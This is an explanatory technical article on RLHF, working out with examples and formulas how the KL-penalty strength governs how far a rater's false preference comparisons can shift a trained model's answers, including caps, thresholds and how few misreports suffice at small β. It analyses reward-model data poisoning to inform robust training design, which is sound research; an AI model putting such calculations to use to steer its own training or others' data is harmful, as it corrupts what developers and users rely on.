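# How KL-regularization strength governs the policy gains from manipulating a reward model

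## How rater comparisons become a trained model's behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Raters compare responses, a second model learns from those comparisons to give any response a numerical score, and the developer trains the language model to produce responses that score well. Usually the developer also subtracts from the score a penalty that grows as the trained model drifts from its starting point. A rater who misreports comparisons changes the scores, and the strength of the penalty determines how much that change affects the text users read.

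Researchers at OpenAI developed the recipe for language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used it to train a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a chosen style and summarize articles. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to train larger models to summarize Reddit posts.

Suppose a user asks whether their town should build a tram line. The model has two possible responses, A, which argues for the tram, and B, which argues against it. One of the raters wants users to get A.

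### From comparisons to rewards

Developers buy many of their comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues recruited raters through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling services, and collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries. Ziegler and colleagues showed raters four responses at a time and asked for the best; 5,000 such choices were enough for the style tasks, but they used 60,000 for summarization. Consumer products now collect preference data from their users too. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes chat services that show a user two answers side by side and others that offer a thumbs up or down. Some interfaces let raters mark how much better one response is, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly record only which response was preferred.

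Honest raters often disagree. The OpenAI researchers on the 2019 project agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way comparisons, and with their hired raters on only 38% of the sentiment comparisons and 46% of the summaries. A year later, after much closer training and monitoring, Stiennon and colleagues got raters and researchers to agree on 77% of pairs. A false report therefore doesn't stand out on its own, because even a careful developer expects nearly a quarter of the labels to go against the researchers' judgment.

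The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns these choices into numbers. It gives each response a reward r and assumes that the log-odds of a rater preferring A to B equal the difference between the two rewards:

log [ P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) ] = r(A) − r(B)

The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1−p)), with natural logarithms here and below. They are zero when p is one half, positive above that and negative below. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to both rewards leaves the prediction unchanged, so only differences in reward matter. The developer fits the model by looking for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. With two responses, the fitted difference is the log-odds of A's share of the wins.

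Suppose raters compare A with B a hundred times, and the instructions ask which response informs the reader better. If everyone reported honestly, fifty comparisons would favour each response and the fitted difference would be zero. But ten of the hundred come from the rater who wants A. She thinks B is more informative but marks A all ten times, so the tally becomes 60 to 40 in favour of A and the fitted difference becomes log(60/40), or about 0.41.

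This arithmetic is exact only for an isolated pair of responses. A working reward model is a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, and the developer trains it on comparisons from thousands of prompts at once. False reports about trams can therefore change the scores of responses to other prompts, and honest reports about other prompts can weaken the effect of the false ones.

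### Policies and the distance between them

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. This makes the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before reward training. Suppose π_ref gives response A 20% of the time and response B 80%. These probabilities are separate from the raters' judgments, so the model can write B four times out of five even if raters find the two equally good.

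The standard measure of how far a new policy π has moved from the reference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ], summed over all responses y

If training moves the model from 20% A to an even split, the divergence is

0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) = 0.458 − 0.235 ≈ 0.22

The unit is the nat, because the logarithms are natural. The measure isn't symmetric, so the common term "KL distance" is loose. The reverse move, from an even split to 20% A, comes to 0.19 nats. The divergence also rises steeply when a model favours responses that the reference policy seldom produces. A model that always answered A would be log(1/0.2) = 1.61 nats from this reference. If the reference produced A once in a million times, the figure would be 13.8 nats, and if it never produced A, the figure would be infinite.

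Real training runs move the policy farther than the even split does, because a response has many tokens and each can add to the distance. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats in one experiment. At that distance, a typical response from the trained policy is about three thousand times as probable under that policy as under the old one.

### The regularized objective

The developer looks for the policy that maximizes

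expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation runs over responses that π itself produces, and the whole expression is averaged over prompts. The number β is the KL coefficient. The objective has an exact optimum in closed form, but comparing two candidate policies by hand already shows what β does.

With the manipulated rewards r(A) = 0.41 and r(B) = 0, a model that stays at the reference policy gets an expected reward of 0.2 × 0.41 = 0.08 and no KL penalty. A model that moves to an even split gets 0.20, minus a penalty of β × 0.22. With β = 1, the even split scores −0.02, which is worse than staying, although a smaller move towards A would still score better than staying. With β = 0.1 and the same ten false reports, the even split scores 0.18, more than twice the score for staying.

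Papers differ in what they call the coefficient and where they put it, so its values are easy to misread. In both OpenAI papers, β multiplies the penalty. Lambert writes the same coefficient as λ in some formulas and β in others, and *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) writes it as γ. Dividing the whole objective by β leaves the best policy unchanged but multiplies the reward by 1/β, and some papers call that factor β. In their notation, a large β means weak regularization, and a value of 10 corresponds to 0.1 in the notation above. From here on, β always multiplies the penalty, so a large β means strong regularization, and formulas from papers that use the other convention are converted.

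A value of β also means little without the scale of the rewards. Doubling both β and every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward. Two systems that both report β = 0.05 may therefore be regularized with very different strength. Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's outputs. Stiennon and colleagues only shifted theirs so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero, which leaves the scale unchanged.

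Not every developer fixes β. In the 2019 experiments, runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference. For some experiments the team therefore set a target KL and let a controller adjust β by at most 2% per update, raising it when the KL was above the target and lowering it when the KL was below. With this controller, a manipulation that moves the policy further from the reference also raises β. Lambert says in *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture on regularization, that developers have since returned to a small fixed β, or dropped the KL term entirely in many recipes that use a program instead of a reward model to check answers.

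### Why developers penalize distance

A developer who trusted the reward model completely would set β to zero. The trouble is that a reward model is reliable only near the data behind it. Raters judged responses from one distribution, and, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the problem, the optimized policy defines a new one. Ziegler and colleagues gave this as one purpose of the penalty: it keeps the policy within the range where the reward is valid. (It also keeps the policy's outputs varied, and in their style tasks it kept the text coherent, which the raters' judgments of style did not cover.)

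Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early version of their reward model at a range of β values, then asked raters to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, raters' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and at the strongest optimization tested, its scores were anti-correlated with human judgment. This is called over-optimization, and small errors in the reward model are enough to cause it, even without malice. The team's 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, for example, was biased towards long summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while humans preferred it 76.4% of the time.

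The benefit of the KL penalty is less clear than its popularity suggests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports experiments that trained policies on an imperfect proxy for a "gold" reward model, which stood in for true human preferences. In these experiments, adding a KL penalty kept the policy closer to the reference and raised the proxy score it reached at a given KL, but did not measurably improve the gold score at that KL. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL regularization a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage a bad proxy can do without improving the proxy.

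That description fits manipulation fairly well. The usual argument for the KL penalty is that the reward model makes errors far from its training data, whereas a false comparison is an error in that data. The comparison may well involve responses that the reference policy often writes, so the reward model can be wrong about A where it has the most evidence. The penalty still restrains the policy there, but as a side effect.

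### Best-of-n

A developer can also use a reward model without changing the language model. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt from the reference policy, scores each one and returns the one with the highest reward. Lambert notes that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query.

Best-of-n has no β, but n plays the corresponding role. With n = 1, the user gets a draw from the reference policy, and with a larger n, the reward model selects from more candidates. The returned responses follow a different distribution from single draws, so they also have a KL divergence from the reference, and researchers can use it to compare best-of-n with KL-regularized training. Best-of-n is also open to over-optimization. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) fitted a single law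 for how performance depends on the KL budget when the reward model is learned from a limited number of comparisons. The law held for both best-of-n and policies that maximize the regularized objective.

### What a manipulator gains

The ten false reports raised A's reward by 0.41 relative to B's. That number is the reward shift, Δ: the change in a response's learned reward, relative to the alternatives, that a manipulation causes. (*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses the phrase for something else, the mismatch between the responses a reward model learned from and those it later scores.)

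The honest policy is the one that training would have produced if every rater had reported truthfully. In the tram example, the honest rewards are equal, so moving away from the reference policy would add a KL penalty without raising the expected reward. The honest policy is therefore the reference policy, which gives A a probability of 20%. The manipulation gain is how much the manipulator's expected utility rises above its value under the honest policy. If the manipulator values A at 1 and B at 0, her gain is the increase in the probability of A. A trained model that gave each response a probability of 50% would give her a gain of 0.3.

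*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) formalises this. Each rater has a true reward function, and the rater's utility is the expected value of that function under the final policy. Raters' choices are random draws from the Bradley–Terry model, using their true rewards if they are truthful and false ones if they are manipulating. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by manipulating, whatever the others report, and ε-strategyproof if no rater can gain more than ε. Manipulation in this setting is often exaggeration. For example, a rater with a mild preference for A, who might honestly choose it 60% of the time, chooses it every time instead. The tram rater is a cruder case, since her wishes about the outcome favour the answer she thinks is worse, but both raters gain in the same way.

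Their definition bases the rater's utility on the final policy. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, instead model raters who misreport to pull the system's aggregate of their feedback towards their own preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues reply that people care about what the policy does and have little reason to care about an intermediate estimate. That seems right for the tram rater. A reward shift of 0.41 benefits her only if the model answers A more often, and how much more often depends on β.

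## From a reward shift to a change in output probability: the exact formula

For any rewards and any β above zero, exactly one policy maximizes the regularized objective. To find it, multiply each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescale the products so that they sum to one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

This is the tilted policy, and it determines how much the tram rater gains from her ten false reports. The reports gave A a reward of 0.41 and left B at zero. With β = 1, A's reference probability of 0.2 grows by a factor of exp(0.41), or about 1.5, and B's stays at 0.8. The products are 0.3 and 0.8, their sum Z is 1.1, and the model answers A 27% of the time. With β = 0.1, the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and the model answers A 94% of the time. The honest policy answers A 20% of the time at either setting, so her manipulation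 gain is 0.07 with β = 1 and 0.74 with β = 0.1.

### Why the tilted policy is the optimum

The proof is a few lines of algebra, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in full. It can treat one prompt at a time, because the objective is an average over prompts and the policy can choose its probabilities separately for each. For one prompt, the objective is

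Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

Any reward r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β). Substituting that and collecting the two sums gives

−β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

The denominators are almost a policy, except that they sum to Z instead of one. By the definition of π*, each denominator equals Z × π*(y). Z is the same for every response, so its logarithm comes out of the sum, and what remains is a KL divergence:

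objective = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π and π* are identical. So π* is the unique optimum, and its score is β log Z.

In the earlier tram example with β = 1, the best possible score is log 1.1, or 0.095. The even split lies 0.116 nats from the tilted policy, so its score should be 0.095 − 0.116 = −0.02, which matches the direct calculation.

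The formula is older than language models. Rafailov and colleagues credit several earlier papers, including one that Peters and Schaal published in 2007 on learning control for robots. Ziegler and colleagues stated the formula for language models in 2019. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, write the objective in the form above for the special case where a response's reward is the model's own log-probability for it. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) cites Todorov's 2009 work, among others, for interpreting the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and the tilted policy as the posterior. This interpretation fits manipulation well because a false report is false evidence for A, and β determines how heavily the policy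 weighs it.

The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution over responses and that training finds the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues tested the second assumption on a small GPT-2 model, with a sentiment classifier as a known reward. They estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training samples, the number they used in their main experiments, the trained policy's reward was still well below the optimum at the same KL. More training closed most of the gap. So a short run may not reach the policy that the formula gives.

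### The log-odds rule

Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B removes Z:

log [ π*(A) / π*(B) ] = log [ π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ] + [ r(A) − r(B) ] / β

Now suppose a manipulation raises r(A) by Δ and leaves every other reward alone. Let p be A's probability under the honest policy at the same β (with unequal honest rewards, p itself varies with β). A's product grows by a factor of exp(Δ/β) while all the others stay the same, so the odds of A against everything else grow by that factor. On the log-odds scale, the manipulation simply adds Δ/β. In probabilities, p becomes

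p′ = p exp(Δ/β) / [ 1 − p + p exp(Δ/β) ]

Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every response's reward on a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A rater who lowers the reward of every alternative by Δ therefore has the same effect on that policy as one who raises A's reward by Δ.

For a very small shift, the probability rises at a rate of p(1 − p)/β per unit of reward. The rate peaks at 1/(4β) when the honest policy is evenly split, and at p = 1% it is about a twenty-fifth of that. This can make rare responses look safe. They aren't, if β is small. Turning the rule around, moving a response from p to q takes a shift of

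Δ = β × [ log-odds of q − log-odds of p ]

Raising a response's probability from one in a million to 50% therefore requires a reward shift of 13.8β. With β = 1, the shift is 13.8, which corresponds to moving the raters' vote from even to a million to one. With β = 0.05, the shift is 0.69, which corresponds to moving it from even to two to one. This is harder in practice because raters mostly compare responses written by the reference policy, so they will almost never see a one-in-a-million response. The reward model would have to generalize to it from their false reports on similar responses.

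The developer loses much less than the manipulator gains. Under the honest rewards, the manipulated policy's objective is lower than the honest policy's by β times the KL divergence between them. For a small shift Δ, this shortfall is about p(1 − p)Δ²/(2β), so it grows with the square of Δ, while the manipulator's gain is proportional to Δ. With p = 50%, β = 1 and Δ = 0.1, the response's probability rises by 2.5 percentage points and the honest objective falls by about 0.001. Liu proves more generally that if the reward error never exceeds β/2, the shortfall at a single decision is at most three quarters of the error's variance divided by β. Even a developer who knew the honest rewards and tracked the average score would have trouble noticing a small manipulation.

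### Sets of responses

A real model can produce many responses that favour the tram line, and the rater presumably doesn't mind which one users get. Let S be the set of all such responses, and p their total honest probability. If every response in S gains the same Δ, the rule applies to S as if it were a single response.

Usually the shifts will be uneven. Write δ(y) for the shift in response y's reward. The manipulated policy multiplies each honest probability by exp(δ(y)/β) and rescales, so the odds of S grow by the factor

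(average of exp(δ/β) within S) / (average of exp(δ/β) outside S)

with each average weighted by the honest policy's probabilities.

Suppose the honest model favours the tram half the time, in ten equally likely wordings, and the manipulation raises the reward of just one of them by 0.41. With β = 1, the average multiplier within S is 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.05, and the probability of S rises from 50% to 51%. With β = 0.1, the average multiplier is about 6.7, the probability of S rises to 87%, and that single wording makes up three quarters of all replies. The gain therefore depends roughly on the average shift across S when regularization is strong, but when it is weak, raising one well-chosen wording works nearly as well as raising all ten.

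S can also be the set of all responses that begin with "Yes", in which case the averages run over every possible continuation. Applying Δ/β to each token separately would be a mistake. Tomihari and Sato prove for their special case that adjusting next-token probabilities one at a time can't in general reproduce the tilted policy, because the right adjustment depends on all the possible continuations.

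### A cap on what a shift can do

Sometimes nobody knows which responses a manipulation favoured or how common they were, only that it moved rewards by small amounts. That is enough for a limit. Suppose the largest and smallest values of δ on a prompt differ by at most Δ. Then no event, meaning no set of responses whatever, can rise in probability by more than

tanh( Δ / 4β )

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that stays close to its argument for small values and levels off at one.

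The bound holds because, for any set S, the average of exp(δ/β) within S is at most its overall maximum, and the average outside S is at least its overall minimum. The ratio of the first average to the second is therefore at most exp(Δ/β), so the log-odds of S rise by at most c = Δ/β.

A rise of c in log-odds adds the most probability when it starts at log-odds of −c/2. Let σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which converts log-odds x into a probability. A rise from x to x + c then adds σ(x + c) − σ(x), and this gain is largest when σ has the same slope at both ends. The slope of σ is the same at x and −x and gets smaller as x moves away from zero in either direction, so the slopes match when x + c = −x, or x = −c/2. The gain is then σ(c/2) − σ(−c/2), which simplifies to tanh(c/4).

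The same cap applies to the increase in the manipulator's expected utility if her utility for each response lies between 0 and 1. Her expected utility is then the average, over all thresholds between 0 and 1, of the probability that the response's utility exceeds the threshold. None of those probabilities can rise by more than the cap, so their average can't either.

The table gives the cap for a shift of 0.1, which a manipulation produces by turning a 50–50 vote into a 52.5–47.5 one.

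| β | Δ/β | Cap on the rise | Change that attains the cap | New probability of a 1% response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 48.75% to 51.25% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.245 | 37.75% to 62.25% | 2.7% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.987 | 0.67% to 99.33% | 99.6% |

With β = 1, manipulation can raise the probability of the output the manipulator wants by at most 2.5 percentage points. With β = 0.01, the cap rules out almost nothing. The last column shows that the worst case is then an ordinary one, since the responses that gain the most are ones the honest model gives less than 1% of the time.

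### From votes to outputs

Return to an isolated pair of responses, where the fitted reward difference is the log-odds of A's share of the vote. Write s for that share. Putting it into the log-odds rule gives the whole chain in one line:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [ π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ] × [ s / (1 − s) ]^(1/β)

Suppose honest raters would split evenly and misreports bring A's share to 55%. The reward shift is log(55/45), or 0.20. If the reference policy is also evenly split, the trained model gives A

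- 55% of the time with β = 1,
- 88% with β = 0.1,
- 98% with β = 0.05.

The tram example's reference policy gives A a probability of only 20%, and the same misreports raise it to 23%, 65% and 93%. A reference policy that gives the manipulator's preferred output a low probability keeps its final probability lower, but not by much at β = 0.05.

Calculus gives the exchange rate between votes and outputs. A small change in s moves A's probability p by

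p(1 − p) / [ β s(1 − s) ]

times as much. When the vote and the policy are both evenly split, the rate is 1/β. One percentage point of votes then buys one point of output at β = 1 and initially ten points at β = 0.1. The number of votes doesn't appear in the formula, only the share. Five misreports in a hundred comparisons have the same effect as five hundred in ten thousand.

### When outputs reproduce the vote

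The 55% at β = 1 in the example above is no coincidence. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, one that gives every response the same probability, the tilted policy reduces to

π*(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

For two responses this is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the model gives each response as often as raters prefer it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this preference matching and argue that developers should want it, at least on matters of opinion. In one of their examples, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. Maximizing reward with no regularization produces a model that always names the more popular dish, even if the split is 51 to 49, so its answers don't show the proportions.

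Under preference matching, a manipulator's misreports move output probabilities by as much as they move the vote. When the honest vote and the reference policy are both even, a β below 1 amplifies their effect on outputs and a β above 1 damps it.

No real language model is a uniform reference. Xiao and colleagues point out that a skewed reference policy passes its skew to the trained model even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. If the reference favours B over A by 99 to 1 and β = 1, an evenly divided vote still produces a model that answers B 99% of the time. They call the extreme case, in which the minority view almost disappears, preference collapse. When they drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the reference model's relative probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, while the reward model's were much more evenly spread. They suspect response length is partly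 responsible, because each extra token multiplies the response's probability by another number below one.

That suggests some caution in interpreting the finding, because the probability of one text can collapse relative to another's without the same happening to the positions they argue for. A long answer in favour of the tram can be millions of times less probable than a short one against it, even if the model argues for the tram half the time, because there are vastly more long answers.

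Xiao and colleagues also tried to remove the skew by replacing the KL penalty with a reward for varied output, which amounts to using a uniform reference with β = 1. On OPT-1.3B, an older open model from Meta, the resulting output was close to gibberish. Its perplexity, which rises as the average token becomes less probable, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the ordinary KL penalty. Nearly all strings of tokens are meaningless, and a uniform reference does not exclude them. Their working version applies the KL penalty only to responses to which the reference model assigns very low probability. On Llama-2-7B with β = 1, this reduced the divergence between the model's pairwise preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, which is still far from an exact match.

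### The scale of the rewards

Every formula above divides all rewards and shifts by β, so the effect of the same misreports depends on the scale of the rewards.

With the earlier shift of 0.20, an evenly split reference policy and β = 0.1, the model answers A 88% of the time if rewards stay on the Bradley–Terry scale. But many developers rescale their rewards before training the policy, which changes this percentage even though the misreports and the reported β stay the same. If the raw rewards have a standard deviation of 2 and the developer divides them by 2, the shift shrinks to 0.10 and the model answers A 73% of the time. If the raw standard deviation is 0.5, dividing by 0.5 doubles the shift to 0.40 and the model answers A 98% of the time.

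A more useful number is the ratio of β to the reward spread, the standard deviation of rewards among the reference policy's responses to a prompt. Because Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards, their coefficients come close to this ratio: 0.1 for summarizing news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation could raise an event's probability by at most 24 percentage points in the first system and 68 in the second. (Their scaling pools all prompts, so the spread on any single prompt may be larger or smaller.)

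Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, use the inverse convention for β, under which the cap above becomes tanh(βΔ/4).

### Unanimous labels

Each false vote shifts the reward more when the vote is already lopsided. Raising A's share from 50% to 55% takes fifty false reports in a thousand and shifts its reward by about 0.2. Raising it from 99% to 99.2% produces about the same shift with only about two. If every recorded vote favours A, the fitted reward difference is infinite.

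*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that an infinite reward difference is still infinite after dividing by β, so the tilted policy never answers B, no matter how large β is. A vote can be unanimous even when raters as a whole disagree. If 80% of raters prefer A, three independent comparisons will all favour A about half the time. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) notes that RLHF data typically contain only one comparison for a given pair of responses, and a single vote is always unanimous. Taken literally, the formula would let one false report on an otherwise unrated pair eliminate the losing response.

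Reward models don't behave this way in practice. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that developers regularize the reward model, so it underfits and never reaches the infinite values that would fit the votes perfectly. This has little to do with the KL penalty, but it keeps the reward difference finite, so β can affect the policy. Suppose the reward model predicts that raters prefer A 99% of the time, which is a reward difference of 4.6. If the reference policy answers A 20% of the time, as in the tram example, the new policy answers A 96% of the time with β = 1 but only 39% with β = 5.

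Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues built on the tilted-policy formula, lacks this protection. They solved the formula for the reward,

r(y) = β log [ π*(y) / π_ref(y) ] + β log Z

and substituted the result into the Bradley–Terry model. Z cancels, and the developer can fit the policy to the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model. But then no underfitted reward model stands between a unanimous vote and the policy. Unless the developer stops training early, the policy's own log-odds head towards infinity.

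One remedy is to keep the rewards finite. Hong and colleagues train a reward model with an added penalty for moving its predicted preferences away from a uniform prior, and prove that the best prediction for a recorded preference then stays below 100%. In the simplest case, with one demonstration and a penalty weight of 1, the best prediction is two thirds, which makes the reward difference log 2, or 0.69. With a weight of 0.1, the prediction is eleven twelfths and the difference is 2.4. Whether this restrains the policy still depends on β. In the tram example, where A's reference probability is 20%, a reward difference of 0.69 raises it to 33% with β = 1 and to 99.6% with β = 0.1.

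Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a different remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the log-odds with the probability of winning a comparison as the reward. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting policy in closed form. It is again a tilted policy, and each response's reward is its average chance of beating a response from the distribution that supplied the comparisons. For two responses, the reward difference is s − 0.5, so even a unanimous vote for A produces a difference of only 0.5. If the reference policy gives each response 50% and β = 1, that difference raises A's probability to 62%.

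This large improvement over 100% is partly just a change of scale. Near an even vote, the IPO reward difference is a quarter of the Bradley–Terry one, so IPO with β = 0.025 responds to a few misreports almost exactly as ordinary RLHF does with β = 0.1. IPO does change the behaviour near unanimity, where two false reports in a thousand no longer count as much as fifty.

*Preference as Reward* raises a further objection.

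*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that the IPO loss controls only the ratio between the probabilities of two compared responses. The loss doesn't hold either probability near its reference value, so both responses can become rare while keeping the prescribed ratio, and a third response that no rater saw can gain the probability they lose. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss has a unique optimum, but their proof assumes that the comparisons cover every response the reference policy can produce. In practice, raters see only a handful of the astronomically many responses a language model can write to each prompt.

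## Theory: when weaker regularization raises the manipulator's gain and when it lowers it

In the tram example, lowering β always increased the rater's gain from the same false reports. But honest raters found the two responses equally good, so the honest policy was the reference policy at every β. If raters honestly prefer one response, lowering β changes the honest policy too, and the manipulation gain is the difference in the rater's payoff between two policies that both change with β.

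Suppose the reference policy writes A and B equally often, and honest raters prefer B about 62% of the time, which puts A's reward 0.5 below B's. A small manipulation raises A's reward by 0.3 and its share of the vote from 38% to 45%. A larger one raises A's reward by 0.6 and its share to 52.5%. A shift of exactly 0.5 would make the two rewards equal. The table gives the probability of A under each policy, with the gain in percentage points in brackets.

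| β | Honest policy | Shift of 0.3 | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 45.0% (7) | 50% (12) | 52.5% (15) |
| 0.2 | 7.6% | 26.9% (19) | 50% (42) | 62.2% (55) |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 11.9% (11) | 50% (49) | 73.1% (72) |
| 0.05 | 0.005% | 1.8% (2) | 50% (50) | 88.1% (88) |

With β = 1, doubling the shift roughly doubles the gain. With β = 0.05, the same doubling raises the gain from 2 points to 88. So weaker regularization always amplifies manipulation for the larger shift, but not always for the smaller one.

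### Why the smaller shift loses its effect

B has the higher honest reward, so the honest policy gives A less and less probability as β falls. The smaller manipulation reduces B's lead from 0.5 to 0.2, so the manipulated policy's probability of A also falls toward zero, but at lower values of β. At first the honest probability falls faster, and the manipulator's gain, which is the difference between the two probabilities, grows. The gain is largest at β ≈ 0.215, where the honest policy answers A 9% of the time and the manipulated policy 28%. Below that, the honest probability has little further to fall, so the manipulated probability falls faster and the gain shrinks. When β is small, the gain is roughly exp(−0.2/β), where 0.2 is B's remaining lead.

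The larger manipulation puts A ahead by 0.1. The two policies now move in opposite directions as β falls, so every reduction in β increases the gain. The gain grows slowly because the lead is small. The model answers A 88% of the time at β = 0.05 and reaches 99% only when β falls to 0.02.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that two responses with equal rewards keep their reference ratio at every β. With an exact tie, the manipulated policy therefore stays at 50%, and the gain levels off at 50 points as the honest probability goes to zero. If the reference gave A only 20%, a tie would keep it there and the gain could never exceed 20 points.

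This also limits every manipulation that falls short of a tie in reward. With two responses, the one with the lower reward can't rise above its reference probability at any β.

The equal-ratio result assumes a policy that can represent any distribution, so it may not hold exactly for real models. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with bigram policies, which can't represent every distribution because they choose each token based only on the one before. Across eight random base models, the variety of the outputs collapsed towards zero as the share of valid outputs approached 100%.

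A manipulator whose preferred response already leads also gains little when β is small, because the honest policy already gives that response nearly always. If the honest reward gap were 0.5 in favour of A, a further shift of 0.3 towards A would raise A's probability by 10 percentage points with β = 0.5, 6 with β = 0.2 and less than 1 with β = 0.1.

### The ranking-reversal threshold

As β goes to zero, the tilted policy puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward, as Aminian and colleagues note. Ties aside, the gain is then 100 points if the manipulation moves A from behind to ahead in reward, and zero otherwise.

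*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a parallel result for a model that chooses between pairs of options with Bradley–Terry probabilities. Scaling up the model's rewards has the same effect as shrinking β when the reference policy gives both options equal probability, and in the limit only the sign of each reward gap matters. The paper also shows that the welfare lost to the remaining randomness in the model's choices is at most a fraction 2 exp(−m/β) of the optimum, where m is the smallest non-zero gap. As β shrinks, the model therefore approaches the limit early on questions with large reward gaps and very late on those with small ones.

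Some systems already use regularization close to zero. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as commonly used. At that value, if the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better one about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. With the same reference policy and rewards on the Bradley–Terry scale, A's probability would be between 1% and 99% only if the vote were within about 0.12 percentage points of even. False reports that don't change the winner of the vote would therefore gain the manipulator almost nothing.

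An uneven reference moves the threshold. GX-Chen and colleagues show that two responses become equally probable when the less common one leads in reward by

β × log (reference probability of the common response / reference probability of the rare one)

In their illustration, the response that the reference favours has a reward of 0.75 and a less common one has a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the policy switches from the first to the second at β ≈ 0.13, and the policies they computed did favour the first at β = 0.15 and the second at β = 0.10. In the tram example, where the reference prefers B by four to one, A needs a reward lead of 1.39β to reach 50%. That is a large lead of 1.39 when β = 1, but only 0.07 when β = 0.05.

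With many responses, A has to beat the alternative with the highest value of r(y) + β log π_ref(y). Beating the average alternative isn't enough when β is small, and the highest-valued alternative may be a response that no rater has seen.

GX-Chen and colleagues regard the concentration on one winner as a defect because it destroys variety. Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation, adjusts the rewards so that every response above a chosen bar ends up equally probable. This makes some manipulation easier. Suppose B's honest reward is 0.5, A's is 0, and the bar is 0.25. The shift of 0.3 raises A's reward above the bar but leaves it below B's, and the model then answers A half the time at every β, even if the reference gives A only 1%. With β = 0.05 and an even reference, the same manipulation raises A's probability by 2 percentage points under ordinary training and by 50 under the adjusted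 rewards.

### A rare response

Now suppose the reference policy writes A only 1% of the time, there is no honest reward gap, and a manipulation raises A's reward by 0.5. The probability of A rises from 1% to 1.6% with β = 1, and to 60% with β = 0.1.

If the reference writes a response half the time, the same shift gains that response 12 points with β = 1, about nineteen times as much as the rare response gains. With β = 0.1, it gains 49 points and the rare response gains 59. The rare response gains more here because it can rise by up to 99 points, given a large enough multiplier, while the common one can rise by at most 50.

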